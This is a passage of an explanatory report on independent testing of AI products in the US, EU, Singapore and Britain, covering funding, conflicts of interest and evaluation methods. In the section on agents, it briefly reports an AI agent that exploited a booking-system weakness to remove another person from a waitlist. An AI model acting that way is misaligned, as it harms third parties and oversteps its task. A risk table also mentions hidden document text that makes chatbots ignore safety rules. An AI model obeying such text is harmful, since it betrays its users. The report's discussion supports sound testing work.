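When Ultromics announced the lab's findings, it disclosed the investment and said that the lab operates independently of the fund and follows a standardised method. The lab's report does not mention the investment, and a hospital might read it without seeing the announcement.

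The association owns part of the developer, so it stands to gain if the product succeeds. This conflict is more direct than the one at the heart failure lab, where Mount Sinai owned part of the tester. The association also lends its name to the lab, which collects fees from developers. In other industries, being paid by the companies they inspect has made inspectors more lenient. Dandelion also has a commercial interest because it runs a marketplace where drug companies can use algorithms it has validated (Fierce Healthcare's *Dandelion Health launches AI marketplace for model validation, use in clinical trials*).

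Nothing in the report suggests that the investment changed the numbers, and the lab discloses many of their weaknesses. But the lab's separation from the investment would be more convincing if the association explained who chooses the assumptions and whether anyone involved in the investment can influence the lab. The association and Ultromics were also in contact before the report appeared. In November 2025, Ultromics' chief executive, Ross Upton, spoke about the lab at the association's annual meeting. American Heart Association's *Scientific Sessions 2025* (2025) lists him on a panel with Lee Schwamm, a neurologist and association volunteer whom Ultromics later quoted in its announcement.

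Ultromics presented the findings more favourably than the lab did. The lab writes that its report is not an "endorsement, certification, validation, or regulatory approval" and does not imply that the American Heart Association has verified EchoGo's accuracy. Roger Owens, Ultromics' chief commercial officer, called the assessment "clinically meaningful validation" and said it showed that the model works consistently. The association encourages this reading by saying on its website that the lab "validates performance". DAIC's *AI Could Help ID Hidden Heart Failure Nine Months Earlier* (2026), an article in a cardiology trade magazine, repeated the company's announcement almost word for word.

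### No unfavourable reports

The lab does not appear to have published an unfavourable assessment, or any report other than the one on EchoGo. The association's page about the lab lists no assessed products. The lab is new and had only a few models waiting at its launch, so there may be no bad results to publish. It has not released a technical report on EchoGo, so hospitals can read a projection of lives saved but not a full account of how accurate the product was for different groups of patients.

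Dandelion has published unfavorable results when foundations paid for the testing. With money from the SCAN Foundation, it tested AI models that interpret ECGs and found that many were less accurate for patients over 65 and that models trained on urban data often did poorly in rural areas (Dandelion Health's *Dandelion Releases Report on AI Bias and Health Equity*). Its summary of the findings did not name the products, however, so a hospital could not tell from it whether the model it was about to buy was one of the less accurate ones. An earlier free service, which the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation funded in 2023, kept developers' names secret and released results to others only with the developer's permission.

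## Europe's publicly subsidised testing facilities

American labs have struggled to find anyone willing to pay for testing, but in the European Union taxpayers cover much of the cost. The European Commission (the EU's executive) and national governments jointly fund networks of Testing and Experimentation Facilities, or TEFs, where companies can try out AI products in hospitals, factories, farms and cities. The Commission puts the budgets at €40 million to €60 million per network and over €220 million in total.

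TEF-Health covers medicine, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing and CitCom.ai covers cities. EnerTEF, added later for the energy sector, runs from November 2025 to October 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Common European-scale Energy Artificial Intelligence Federated Testing and Experimentation Facility*.

The EU pays half of each partner's costs, and the partner must find the rest, usually from its national or regional government. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reprints the Commission's guidance for applicants, describes each network as a set of nodes. A node usually consists of test sites in one country, such as a hospital working with a technical institute. The Commission expected to give each node about €5 million, with national funders contributing the same amount.

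The facilities are meant for products that already work in the laboratory. EU programmes rate products on a nine-step scale called the technology readiness level. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle, and at level 9 the product is approved and in full production. The TEFs concentrate on levels 6 to 8, which run from a demonstration in realistic conditions to a finished system.

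### TEF-Health and its partners

The Charité, Berlin's university hospital, coordinates TEF-Health, which has €60 million to spend between January 2023 and December 2027. Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026) counts 52 partners in nine countries, six of which contribute national money: Belgium, France, Germany, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. The partners include hospitals, universities and established testing organisations such as France's LNE and Germany's TÜV, according to TEF-Health's *About*.

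Its public catalogue lists 346 services from 35 institutions. Some give a developer access to patient records or a hospital ward. CETIC, a Belgian research centre, offers simulated data and tools for testing cybersecurity, according to EBRAINS's *Service Provider's Pitches #1*. Other services offer advice on getting a product approved.

### From application to test report

A Portuguese start-up that wanted a hospital to test its model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays could have applied through TEF-Health's Portuguese call for applications, which ran from February 2024 to the end of May 2026. Applicants had to prove that they were small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and declare that their product had reached at least level 4 on the readiness scale. They then ranked up to three services by preference.

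Expert evaluators scored the application from 1 to 7 on six criteria, including the novelty of the product, the medical need for it and the company's ability to pay. The start-up needed a weighted average of at least 5. One criterion, worth 20% of the total, asked whether the product could move up the readiness scale within six months. The evaluators could give only a 1 or a 7 for it, so it had a large effect on who got in:

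- With a 1, the start-up needed an average of 6 on everything else, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.
- With a 7, it needed only 4.5, since 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.

Favouring products with good prospects makes sense for a programme meant to bring products to market. But a hospital might most want an independent test of a product with doubtful prospects, and that product would have had a harder time getting into the programme.

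Successful applicants heard back within 45 working days. TEF-Health then matched them with a tester, which quoted a price and signed a contract if it had the capacity. After the work, the company received an evaluation report.

For the X-ray model, the obvious choice was "clinical model validation" at São João hospital in Porto, listed at €0 to €52. The list does not give a unit, but the price is probably per hour, because another service on the list has an hourly rate. If so, a 100-hour validation would cost €5,200 before any discount. Though incomplete, this is more pricing information than BeeKeeperAI was willing to publish for its heart failure lab.

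In France, testing could be free. The Health Data Hub, a public body that arranges access to French medical records, invited applications from January to April 2026. It offered successful companies a secure workspace for three years, help obtaining records from the organisations that hold them, and expert support. They could also ask the Hub to analyse the data and deliver its code and a report within 60 days. The companies still had to pay their own staff, and the Hub covered only part of the fees for some databases.

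### How state-aid rules allow the discounts

EU law restricts state aid, which is public support that gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. A free test is state aid, so TEF-Health relies on two exemptions. One lets governments support innovation by SMEs, up to €220,000 per company over three years under the Portuguese call. The other, the de minimis rule, covers amounts too small to distort competition much, up to €300,000 per company over three years.

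To keep track of these limits, each node needs a price list even for services it gives away. The calculation is simple:

aid received = list price − price paid.

A company that pays €2,000 for a test listed at €10,000 receives €8,000 in aid, as a discount rather than cash. The tester issues a certificate for that amount, which counts towards the company's aid limit. Large companies can also use the facilities, but they pay the full price.

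The discounts depend on where a company is based. The Commission advised that SMEs from anywhere in the EU should be able to use the TEFs, even if their own country had not helped pay for them. But the Portuguese call limited discounts to companies with a Portuguese tax number, so a Spanish start-up would have to pay full price for the same test. France accepted companies from across the EU and the wider European Economic Area, provided their owners were also based there.

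The *Interim evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026), by the outside consultants Technopolis Group, found that affordable pricing for small companies was a "significant challenge". Overheads differ from node to node, and state-aid rules complicate the final price, especially when the customer is in another country. Only 23 of the 158 services TEF-Health has contracted crossed a national border, according to its *Impact*.

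A European network could be ideal for external validation because its hospitals differ in patients, equipment and medical practice. But if a Portuguese start-up can afford to test only in Portuguese hospitals, it will not find out whether its model works in Slovakia.

### Notified bodies and the AI Act

A good report from TEF-Health does not give a company the right to sell its product. Under the EU's medical device rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body. The notified body examines the developer's evidence and quality management system. If satisfied, it issues the certificate, and the developer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. The developer may submit a TEF report as part of its evidence, but the notified body doesn't have to accept it. The Commission's guidance states that TEFs should not be seen as replacing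 certification bodies.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Medical AI that must be assessed by a notified body under the device rules falls into this class. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, developers can assess their own compliance, so the Act does not automatically create demand for outside testers.

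*Article 84* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures". These carry out tests for market surveillance authorities, the national agencies that check whether products on sale are legal, and give them technical advice. *Recital 152* says the structures are meant to support enforcement and strengthen member states' capacity. The TEFs have a different role under the Act and can provide facilities and expertise for regulatory sandboxes run by national authorities.

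An amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave developers longer to prepare for the high-risk duties. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When it proposed the amendment, the European Commission cited delays in designating national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance, and a lack of agreed technical standards.

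Under the AI Act's new dates, the first set of duties begins only four weeks before TEF-Health's funding ends on 31 December 2027, and the duties for medical devices begin seven months after it ends. A start-up with little money might reasonably put off its AI Act preparations until 2028, when the subsidised tests may no longer exist.

The delay could also help the facilities, since companies would have more time to fix the faults that tests reveal. Without agreed standards, testers could point out gaps in a company's documents but had no settled pass mark. The medical device rules already apply, so developers of medical AI still need help with those.

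### What the facilities have done

The TEFs started slowly. When they launched in 2023, the software foundation FIWARE announced that all four would be open by January 2024. In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors (2024) reported that the Commission had launched less than a third, by budget, of its planned infrastructure for helping small companies develop and adopt AI, a category that includes the TEFs. The auditors also found that some of the launched projects were not yet providing services. The European Commission (2024) replied that its AI facilities had been fully operational since March.

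By the end of 2024, the four TEFs had supported 311 users, including 53 SMEs, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025). That 17% share is low for a scheme whose discounts are meant for small companies. The evaluation had no systematic data on how the users benefited, and noted that organisations funded by the programme were not formally required to track the people and companies they served.

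According to TEF-Health's own, more recent figures, it had signed contracts for 158 services with 100 organisations by August 2026, and 95% of those whose size it knew were SMEs. Services are counted once the contract is signed, so some of the work may be unfinished. The same page lists 73 organisations as having asked for support, fewer than the 100 with contracts, so the two figures must be counted differently.

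TEF-Health also reports that products moved up the readiness scale by an average of 0.9 levels per service. This measures progress towards the market, and a product can reach a higher level because its paperwork is complete. The average does not show how many models missed cases or raised false alarms. TEF-Health does not report how many products did badly in a test or how many later went on sale.

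CardioAI, which analyses electrocardiograms, is one product that did reach the market. Slides from a July 2026 webinar on EU digital services for health, hosted by DEDEP.eu, describe how. Hospitals were already using the software, and its developer had clinically validated it with several partners, but a notified body had raised objections. The Instituto Pedro Nunes, a Portuguese technology institute that belongs to TEF-Health, helped the developer update its technical documents and correct faults in its quality management. CardioAI then received its CE mark as a class IIa device, the second-lowest of the four main risk classes.

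The Commission's evaluation illustrates the benefits of the TEFs with a similar case. Median Technologies, a French company, makes AI that helps doctors find and treat cancer. LNE reviewed the company's documents on how it developed and evaluated its systems, including its risk analysis, and identified missing information. The review helped Median Technologies prepare for certification, but LNE did not measure how many cancers the software found.

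These two cases may be typical of what small companies can buy. Of the 46 services in the Portuguese call, 17 were regulatory consulting. Only two evaluated an AI model with clinical data, one at São João and one at a hospital group in Coimbra. Others offered usability tests, patient data or business advice.

Some of the work involves measuring performance. The success stories published by TEF-Health (2026) include a comparison of models that track breathing, when people were still and when they were moving a lot, and a clinical evaluation of a robotic support for the arm. But they also include software for hospital paperwork and for purchasing, which would need quite different tests from a model that diagnoses disease.

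### Helping developers and judging their products

A testing and experimentation facility (TEF) works for the developer under a private contract. The developer chooses the service and can keep an unflattering report to itself, unless the contract provides otherwise. When the TEFs opened, however, their promoters described them as consumer protection. FIWARE (2023) called them "filters and safeguards between technology providers and society" and compared them to Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars. The comparison is misleading because Euro NCAP publishes a rating for each car it tests, even if the rating is bad, so that buyers can compare cars.

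Several testers also offer to prepare work that they might later judge. The Health Data Hub will write the plan for a company's study, review a study plan for flaws and analyse the results. The Instituto Pedro Nunes offers both to set up and to audit quality management systems. It also runs usability and software tests, and can supply the person responsible for compliance that the medical device rules require manufacturers to have. A small company may find it convenient to get all this in one place, but a tester that designed a study has a reason to overlook its flaws.

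EU law addresses this problem by separating advice from assessment. A notified body may not advise a manufacturer on a device it is assessing, so a developer can get help from TEF-Health and then have a different organisation assess the device. This protection is imperfect because manufacturers also pay notified bodies, an arrangement that drew criticism after one of them certified a French company's defective breast implants. It also does not protect a hospital that treats a TEF report as an independent verdict.

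The separation could become harder to maintain. EBRAINS's *TEF-Health* lists certification authorities among the network's partners, and the network plans to establish links with notified bodies and try out a faster certification process by the end of 2027. Closer contact could make the tests more useful, since a notified body could explain in advance what evidence it would accept. But an organisation that advised a developer and later assessed its product would need to keep its advisers and assessors apart.

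When the state pays for most of a test, the tester has less to lose by disappointing the developer. The tester still has reasons to be encouraging, because TEF-Health reports its success in terms of companies served and products moved closer to market. Stopping a model from reaching patients might be the network's most valuable result, but it would not raise the average gain in product readiness.

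### When the grants end

The Commission required every network to present a business plan for the period after EU funding. Free services were to last only as long as the funded project. TEF-Health promises "sustained pan-European operations" from 2028 in its road map, but Technopolis Group lists the facilities' long-term viability among the assumptions the scheme depends on. A separate EU project, CoordinaTEF, is to analyse the TEFs' business models and identify what they need to survive, according to Trust-IT Services, a participating company.

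Replacing the public money with fees could be difficult. TEF-Health's €60 million amounts to €12 million a year, and it signed contracts for about 60 services a year between February 2024, when the Portuguese call opened, and August 2026. At that rate, it would have to charge roughly €200,000 per service on average. The real figure should be lower, because some of the grant paid for equipment and data systems that the partners can keep using, but few start-ups could pay even €50,000.

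National funding may end before the European project does. The Portuguese government's *TEF-Health* page lists 31 May 2026 as the expected end of its €2.84 million grant, 19 months before the project finishes. The page shows that only about €718,000 had been paid out, but payments often lag behind the work, so this does not prove that demand was weak.

The European Commission wants to keep the facilities running. *The Digital Europe Programme* (European Commission, 2025) lists them among the programme's flagship achievements and includes plans to add generative AI to their services. The Commission has also proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for the next EU budget, which begins in 2028. If that fund paid for the facilities, small companies could keep their discounts.

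Without subsidies, the nodes would need customers who can pay full price. Large companies could, but only about 5% of TEF-Health's customers so far are too big to count as SMEs. A node short of money might also drop its most expensive tests and keep the regulatory consulting, which doesn't require patients or a hospital ward.

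## Singapore's matching of AI deployers with outside testers

The AI Verify Foundation runs Singapore's main programme for testing AI products. It introduces organisations that use AI to private firms that test it, and asks both to publish how they did the work. It does not offer test sites or patient records through the programme. The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital technology and media.

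The programme covers generative AI, which produces text or other content. Most of the products use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A question to a chatbot may have no single correct answer, so testers first have to decide what a good answer is. With a sepsis alarm, by contrast, testers can compare the score it produces with what happened to the patient.

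In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists products ranging from an airport chatbot to a tool that screens job candidates. Five of the 17 companies counted as deployers were developers that meant to sell their products to other businesses.

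### Rules of the pilot and the sandbox

The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application. The application had to include an LLM or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and it had to be in use or intended for use, which ruled out experiments. The work had to be technical testing rather than a review of the company's procedures.

Testers also had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it. Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model. Even a good model will give bad advice if the search finds an outdated policy, and a test of the model alone would miss this.

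Most of the tests came too late to inform the decision to adopt the product. Of the 17 applications, nine were already in full production, seven were in beta or open to a limited group of users, and only one was still in testing. People oversaw the output in 12 of the 17 cases, so many errors could still be caught.

After the pilot, on 7 July 2025, the AI Verify Foundation opened a standing sandbox where a test can take up to three months. Unlike the sandboxes in American states, it offers no relief from regulation. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the foundation presented the "latest 13" at the same time. Those 13 included a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi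 General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the chatbot developer Fourtitude returned with different testers, which suggests they found the first test useful.

IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires each application to add to the organisers' knowledge, for example by covering a new industry or type of risk. This suits a programme meant to work out how to test AI, but a company that wants a routine check of an ordinary chatbot may not qualify.

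The organisers charge nothing for introductions or guidance. The tester may charge the deployer, particularly if the tester has already done a test for free. The organisers were working on a partial subsidy for these fees. A bank that pays to test a tool for its own staff has good reason to want an honest result, since it will suffer from any errors. A developer that pays for evidence to show its customers has the same mixed motives as one that pays an American lab.

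### Choosing the risks

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most and tested some of them. Accuracy was the most common concern, followed by content safety and compliance with rules specific to the application's use.

IMDA turned lessons from the pilot into voluntary guidelines. The 2025 draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the first full version, added bias in decision making.

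| Risk | Example of a failure | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | A chatbot invents a refund policy | Whether answers match the company's documents, and what happens when a question is outside its subject |
| Undesirable content | It produces hateful or illegal material | How often and how easily this happens, and whether it also refuses harmless requests |
| Data disclosure | It reveals a customer's details | Which kinds of sensitive data users can extract |
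| Adversarial prompts | A user, or text hidden in a document, gets it to ignore its safety rules | Whether it resists common kinds of attack |
| Bias in decision making | It rates equally qualified job applicants differently | Whether results differ between groups, or change when the tester alters only one attribute, such as sex |

IMDA advises organisations to list the ways people will use the application, then ask which risks apply and how serious they are. For a medical chatbot used only by hospital staff, inaccuracy and bias would probably matter more than data disclosure. IMDA still recommends a small test for the lesser risks.

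Some testers started with a long list of known risks and narrowed it down, while others started with what worried the deployer. Fourtitude, whose chatbot serves the public in Malaysia, was concerned about offending religious, cultural and racial sensitivities. A standard harmful-content test written for Western users could easily have missed such offence.

The next step is to turn each risk into something measurable, but even familiar measures can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" may mean that the source supports every claim in an answer, or only that it contradicts none of them. Suppose a bank's records show that a customer has a savings account but not when she opened it. If the application writes that she opened it in 2019, the answer fails the first test and passes the second.

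### Building test cases

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Past records often needed new labels or the removal of personal details, and some applications had no past records. Testers used four kinds of test case, often in combination:

- Ten applications went through simulations of unusual but plausible situations.
- Nine were tested on data made for that particular application, either from past records or invented.
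- Seven went through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
- Five were tested on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers or scoring criteria.

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, shows why one kind of test may not be enough. Guardrails AI, a testing firm, worked with airport staff to invent different types of traveller, then used a language model to generate large numbers of questions they might ask. These questions could expose both false answers and unnecessary refusals. A second firm, PRISM Eval, used software that tried to provoke harmful replies and adjusted each attempt based on the result of the last one.

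Most testers used only a few hundred cases. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow subject and 100 to 200 for a broader one. If an application fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen test prompts will reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an application fails once in 100 requests, 50 prompts have a 39% chance of revealing a failure and 300 have a 95% chance. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance with 300 prompts is only 3%.

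Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote in the pilot's main report that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a failure with a 0.01% rate with 99.99% confidence. IMDA repeats this figure in its starter kit, but the figure is wrong. The formula above gives 10,000 prompts only a 63% chance of catching such a failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testers can't find rare failures by brute force.

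Red teaming can find them faster because it concentrates on likely weaknesses. But the failure rate it produces is hard to interpret. If 20% of deliberate attacks succeed, that doesn't mean 20% of ordinary users will get a harmful answer.

### Scoring the answers

Simple rules work best when there are definite facts to check. Resaro, a testing firm, used them on FinMate, an assistant for people who investigate possible money laundering. The AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025) describes how Resaro compared the names, dates and amounts in FinMate's written summaries with the known facts. The two main measures were precision and recall, which medicine calls positive predictive value and sensitivity. Inventing a payment lowers precision, and leaving out a suspect lowers recall. Resaro used 400 summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 based on deliberately damaged records,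 with errors such as negative ages. It also put 300 questions to FinMate's chatbot, some of which asked for forbidden information. Simple rules were still not enough, because the wording and layout of the answers varied, so Resaro used a language model to extract the facts and wrote custom programs to compare them.

People can judge tone, relevance and other qualities that rules miss, but they are slow and expensive, so most testers in the pilot used a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the application's answer, instructions for assessing it and sometimes an example of a good answer. It can assess thousands of answers, but it may rate longer ones more highly, give the same answer different ratings or share the weaknesses of the model it is judging.

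Testers check the judge by having human experts assess a sample of the same answers. High agreement is not enough, because when errors are rare, a judge that approves every answer will still agree with the experts most of the time.

Suppose that a judge flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, it will flag 32 wrong answers and 48 right ones. The tester will measure an error rate of 8%, twice the true rate. If the experts' sample has revealed how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, the tester can correct the result:

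true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

= (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04.

A small sample makes this correction unreliable. If experts assess 100 answers and find only four wrong, they cannot estimate precisely how many errors the judge misses.

The last decision is the pass mark. IMDA sets no universal one and tells each organisation to choose its own before testing, since a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. It also recommends repeating tests and looking at the worst run as well as the average, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. This advice is sensible for a company testing its own product, but two products a buyer is comparing can both pass after meeting very different standards.

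### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital had built an application to summarise reports on colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps, and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines. Polyps are growths that sometimes become cancerous, so a mistake could mean a patient's next examination comes too late.

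The hospital hoped to use the application widely without a person checking every summary. It already used a popular open-source tool to score the summaries' quality automatically, but didn't know whether experts would agree with the scores. Such scores can give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count may make the whole summary useless.

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) explains how SoftServe, a consulting company, tested the application:

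1. The hospital and its medical experts prepared the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 past reports, with patients' identities removed.
2. The hospital changed the application's instructions so that it would list the eight facts in a format a program could read.
3. SoftServe's program compared each fact with the experts' version.
4. It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
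5. It checked whether the application's output was consistent. For example, a summary that reports no adenomas, a common type of polyp, should not give the size of the largest one.

For the last step, SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as program rules, to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts without relying on another language model. The whole exercise took about 30 hours of the two teams' time.

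The most useful finding was that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. Suppose either several polyps or one large polyp is enough to bring the next examination forward. If a patient has both, the application can miss the large polyp and still recommend the right date. The same mistake could delay the examination of a patient who has only the large polyp. Testing only the final recommendation would not have revealed this weakness.

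The accuracy scores are confidential, and 100 reports were too few to measure accuracy precisely anyway. If the application had given the right recommendation for 95 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly have been from 89% to 98%. SoftServe suggested that about 1,000 reports would be needed to predict performance in real use, which would narrow the range to about 93% to 96%. Small error rates also add up across the eight facts. If the application extracted each fact correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only 85% of reports.

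The test had its own faults. Changing the application's instructions may have changed its answers, so SoftServe did not test exactly what doctors would use. SoftServe's program rules missed some unusual cases, and it did not check the experts' answers for consistency during the pilot. SoftServe also concluded that extracting the facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting them all at once. But the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the correct answers, so it is unclear what SoftServe measured accuracy against.

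SoftServe concluded that experts would have to stay involved once the application was in use. It suggested that the application send doubtful cases to a person and quote the passage supporting each fact to make checking faster.

### A bank's emails to investors

Standard Chartered, an international bank, was trying out an application that drafts emails to wealthy clients. Each draft combines the client's investment preferences, an algorithm's recommendations and the bank's view of the markets. An adviser reviews the draft but could still miss a wrong figure or a sentence that seems to promise a profit.

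According to the AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025), Standard Chartered gave the consulting firm PwC 20 invented client profiles, with two draft emails for each. The bank and PwC created more profiles together, including unusual ones, though the case study does not give the final number. PwC used a language model to check the drafts against their source information for contradictions and for hallucinations, meaning claims with no basis in that information.

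PwC also turned the bank's written instructions to the application into a checklist for the judge. One item was whether an email contained "promissory words". The method is quick to apply to many emails, but it only measures whether they follow the bank's instructions. If the bank had left out a legal requirement, an email could have met every item on the checklist and still broken the law.

To see whether the application gave consistent results, PwC had it write several emails from the same information. A program converted each email into a list of numbers representing its content, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

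similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a and b are the two lists. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means that the emails are more alike. It says little about accuracy, since an application can repeat the same mistake every time. Two emails could also score close to 1 even if one gave a return of 4% and the other 14%.

Human experts scored some of the emails so that PwC could check the judge. The case study doesn't give the number of emails they scored or how often they agreed with the judge, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the judge was.

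The work took about 520 hours of PwC's time and 100 of the bank's, roughly 20 times as long as the hospital's test. The language models cost only a few hundred dollars. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, PwC's labour alone would have cost $78,000, which many small companies could not afford. Internal risk reviews and contract negotiations also delayed the start.

PwC kept the findings confidential but wrote that they revealed "strengths and ambiguities" in the application. Neither company accepts liability for the case study, and PwC warns readers not to rely on it for any purpose other than the pilot.

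### Testing what an agent does

Only three of the pilot's applications used an LLM to direct an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself. Agents have since become more common, and so have reports of problems with them. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was trying to book a gym class when it found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got into the class could have counted this as a success.

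On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a separate starter kit for agents. Testers using it examine an agent's result and, at each stage, which tools it used, what information it accessed, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. They also check that the safeguards work. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and activity logs, and monitoring and retesting.

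Suppose a company wants an agent to pay invoices of up to $1,000. A tester could give it an ordinary invoice, a duplicate and one for $5,000. If the agent does not pay the large invoice, the tester needs the log to find out why. The agent may have recognised the limit, or it may have tried to pay and been stopped by the bank. An agent that tried to pay would be dangerous in a company whose bank had no such check.

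This kind of testing depends on detailed records, which some applications don't keep. A lack of information about what happened inside the application was a problem in four of the pilot's tests. After testing FinMate, Resaro advised developers to plan for logging when they first design a system.

### Accrediting the testers

A company looking for a tester cannot easily tell whether a firm is competent. When Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026, the foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to the government's economic development agency (EDB, 2026). Like CHAI's certification of American labs, the programme accredits testers rather than products.

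The foundation compares a firm's testing services with guidelines such as the starter kit. It also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and requires a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only the services the foundation has assessed, so a firm accredited to test chatbots for harmful content may not be qualified to test an agent.

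Six firms had expressed interest by May: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. In October, IMDA announced that all except Asenion had received accreditation. It is not clear whether Asenion applied. The five accredited firms had all taken part in the pilot, so the foundation already knew their work.

The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, do not mention conflicts of interest, such as a tester's dependence on a developer's repeat business. The foundation wants the testing industry to grow and introduces accredited firms to customers. Rejecting firms would make the scheme more credible but leave deployers with fewer testers to choose from.

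The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Accreditation does not cover changes made after the test, or problems that arise when a company connects the application to other systems.

Accredited firms could also reach different conclusions about the same product. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for standards under which two testers would get the same result for the same system. The pilot did not test whether two firms would agree. Two firms examined Changi Airport's chatbot, but they used different methods to look for different problems.

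Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. The standard is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Experts from more than 35 national standards bodies were due to discuss the proposal in Singapore in April 2026. Testers using the same method could still get different results, because they would need to choose suitable questions and reliable judges. Giving the same application to several accredited firms and comparing their reports could show how much these choices matter.

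### Confidential results and no certificates

Neither the pilot nor the sandbox certifies applications. In both, only the tester and the organisation that submits the application see the results by default. Regulators receive them only if a participant asks to share them, and a participant can keep regulators out of the exercise altogether.

These terms make it easier to take part. A bank is unlikely to volunteer if a competitor or regulator could read how often its software invents facts. Three of the pilot's deployers would not let the foundation publish their names, and the drug company MSD kept the purpose of its application secret. Participants also have less reason to choose an easy test because no certificate is at stake.

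But confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, because CHAI's heart failure lab also let developers keep their results private, and it opened without a single model to test. Singapore's organisers took on the work of finding deployers, at least some tests were free, and participants could advertise their involvement. The testers gained experience and possible customers. These benefits may have mattered more than confidentiality.

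The published case studies are useful to other testers. For example, a hospital with a similar summarising tool could copy SoftServe's separate checks of facts and recommendations. But the case studies don't show hospitals considering a product whether that product worked well.

There is a little evidence that the tests led to improvements. Unique, a Swiss company whose investment research assistant was tested in the pilot, writes in *AI Verify Foundation* that the results helped it adjust the assistant's search function and instructions. It doesn't report how much more accurate the assistant became. Other companies may have made changes without announcing them.

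Companies can also make participation sound like approval. Tookitaki, FinMate's developer, describes its experience in *How Initiatives Like AI Verify Make AI-Governance & Validation Protocols Integral* under the heading "Validation in Action". Resaro tested FinMate, but the foundation did not certify it, and the case study contains no scores. A bank reading the page could easily assume that FinMate had met an official standard.

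The foundation could learn more without identifying anyone. It could ask each participant whether the application met the pass mark set before the test, what the company changed afterwards, and how the new version scored on fresh test cases. With 30 applications, even a count of how many improved would be informative. The organisers cannot produce that count from the pilot because they chose not to see the results.

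## Britain's trials of medical AI run by the regulator

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the trials and publishes the findings, whereas Singapore's regulators see a test result only if a participant shares it. The MHRA oversees medical devices, including software with a medical purpose. In 2024 it set up the AI Airlock to study AI products that existing rules don't suit well. Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and largely assume that a device always works the same way, but software built on a language model does not, and its developer may keep changing it.

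The health department, the National Health Service (NHS) and a coalition of approved bodies take part in the trials. Approved bodies, the British counterpart of the EU's notified bodies, assess all but the lowest-risk devices before companies can sell them.

### Eleven products in two years

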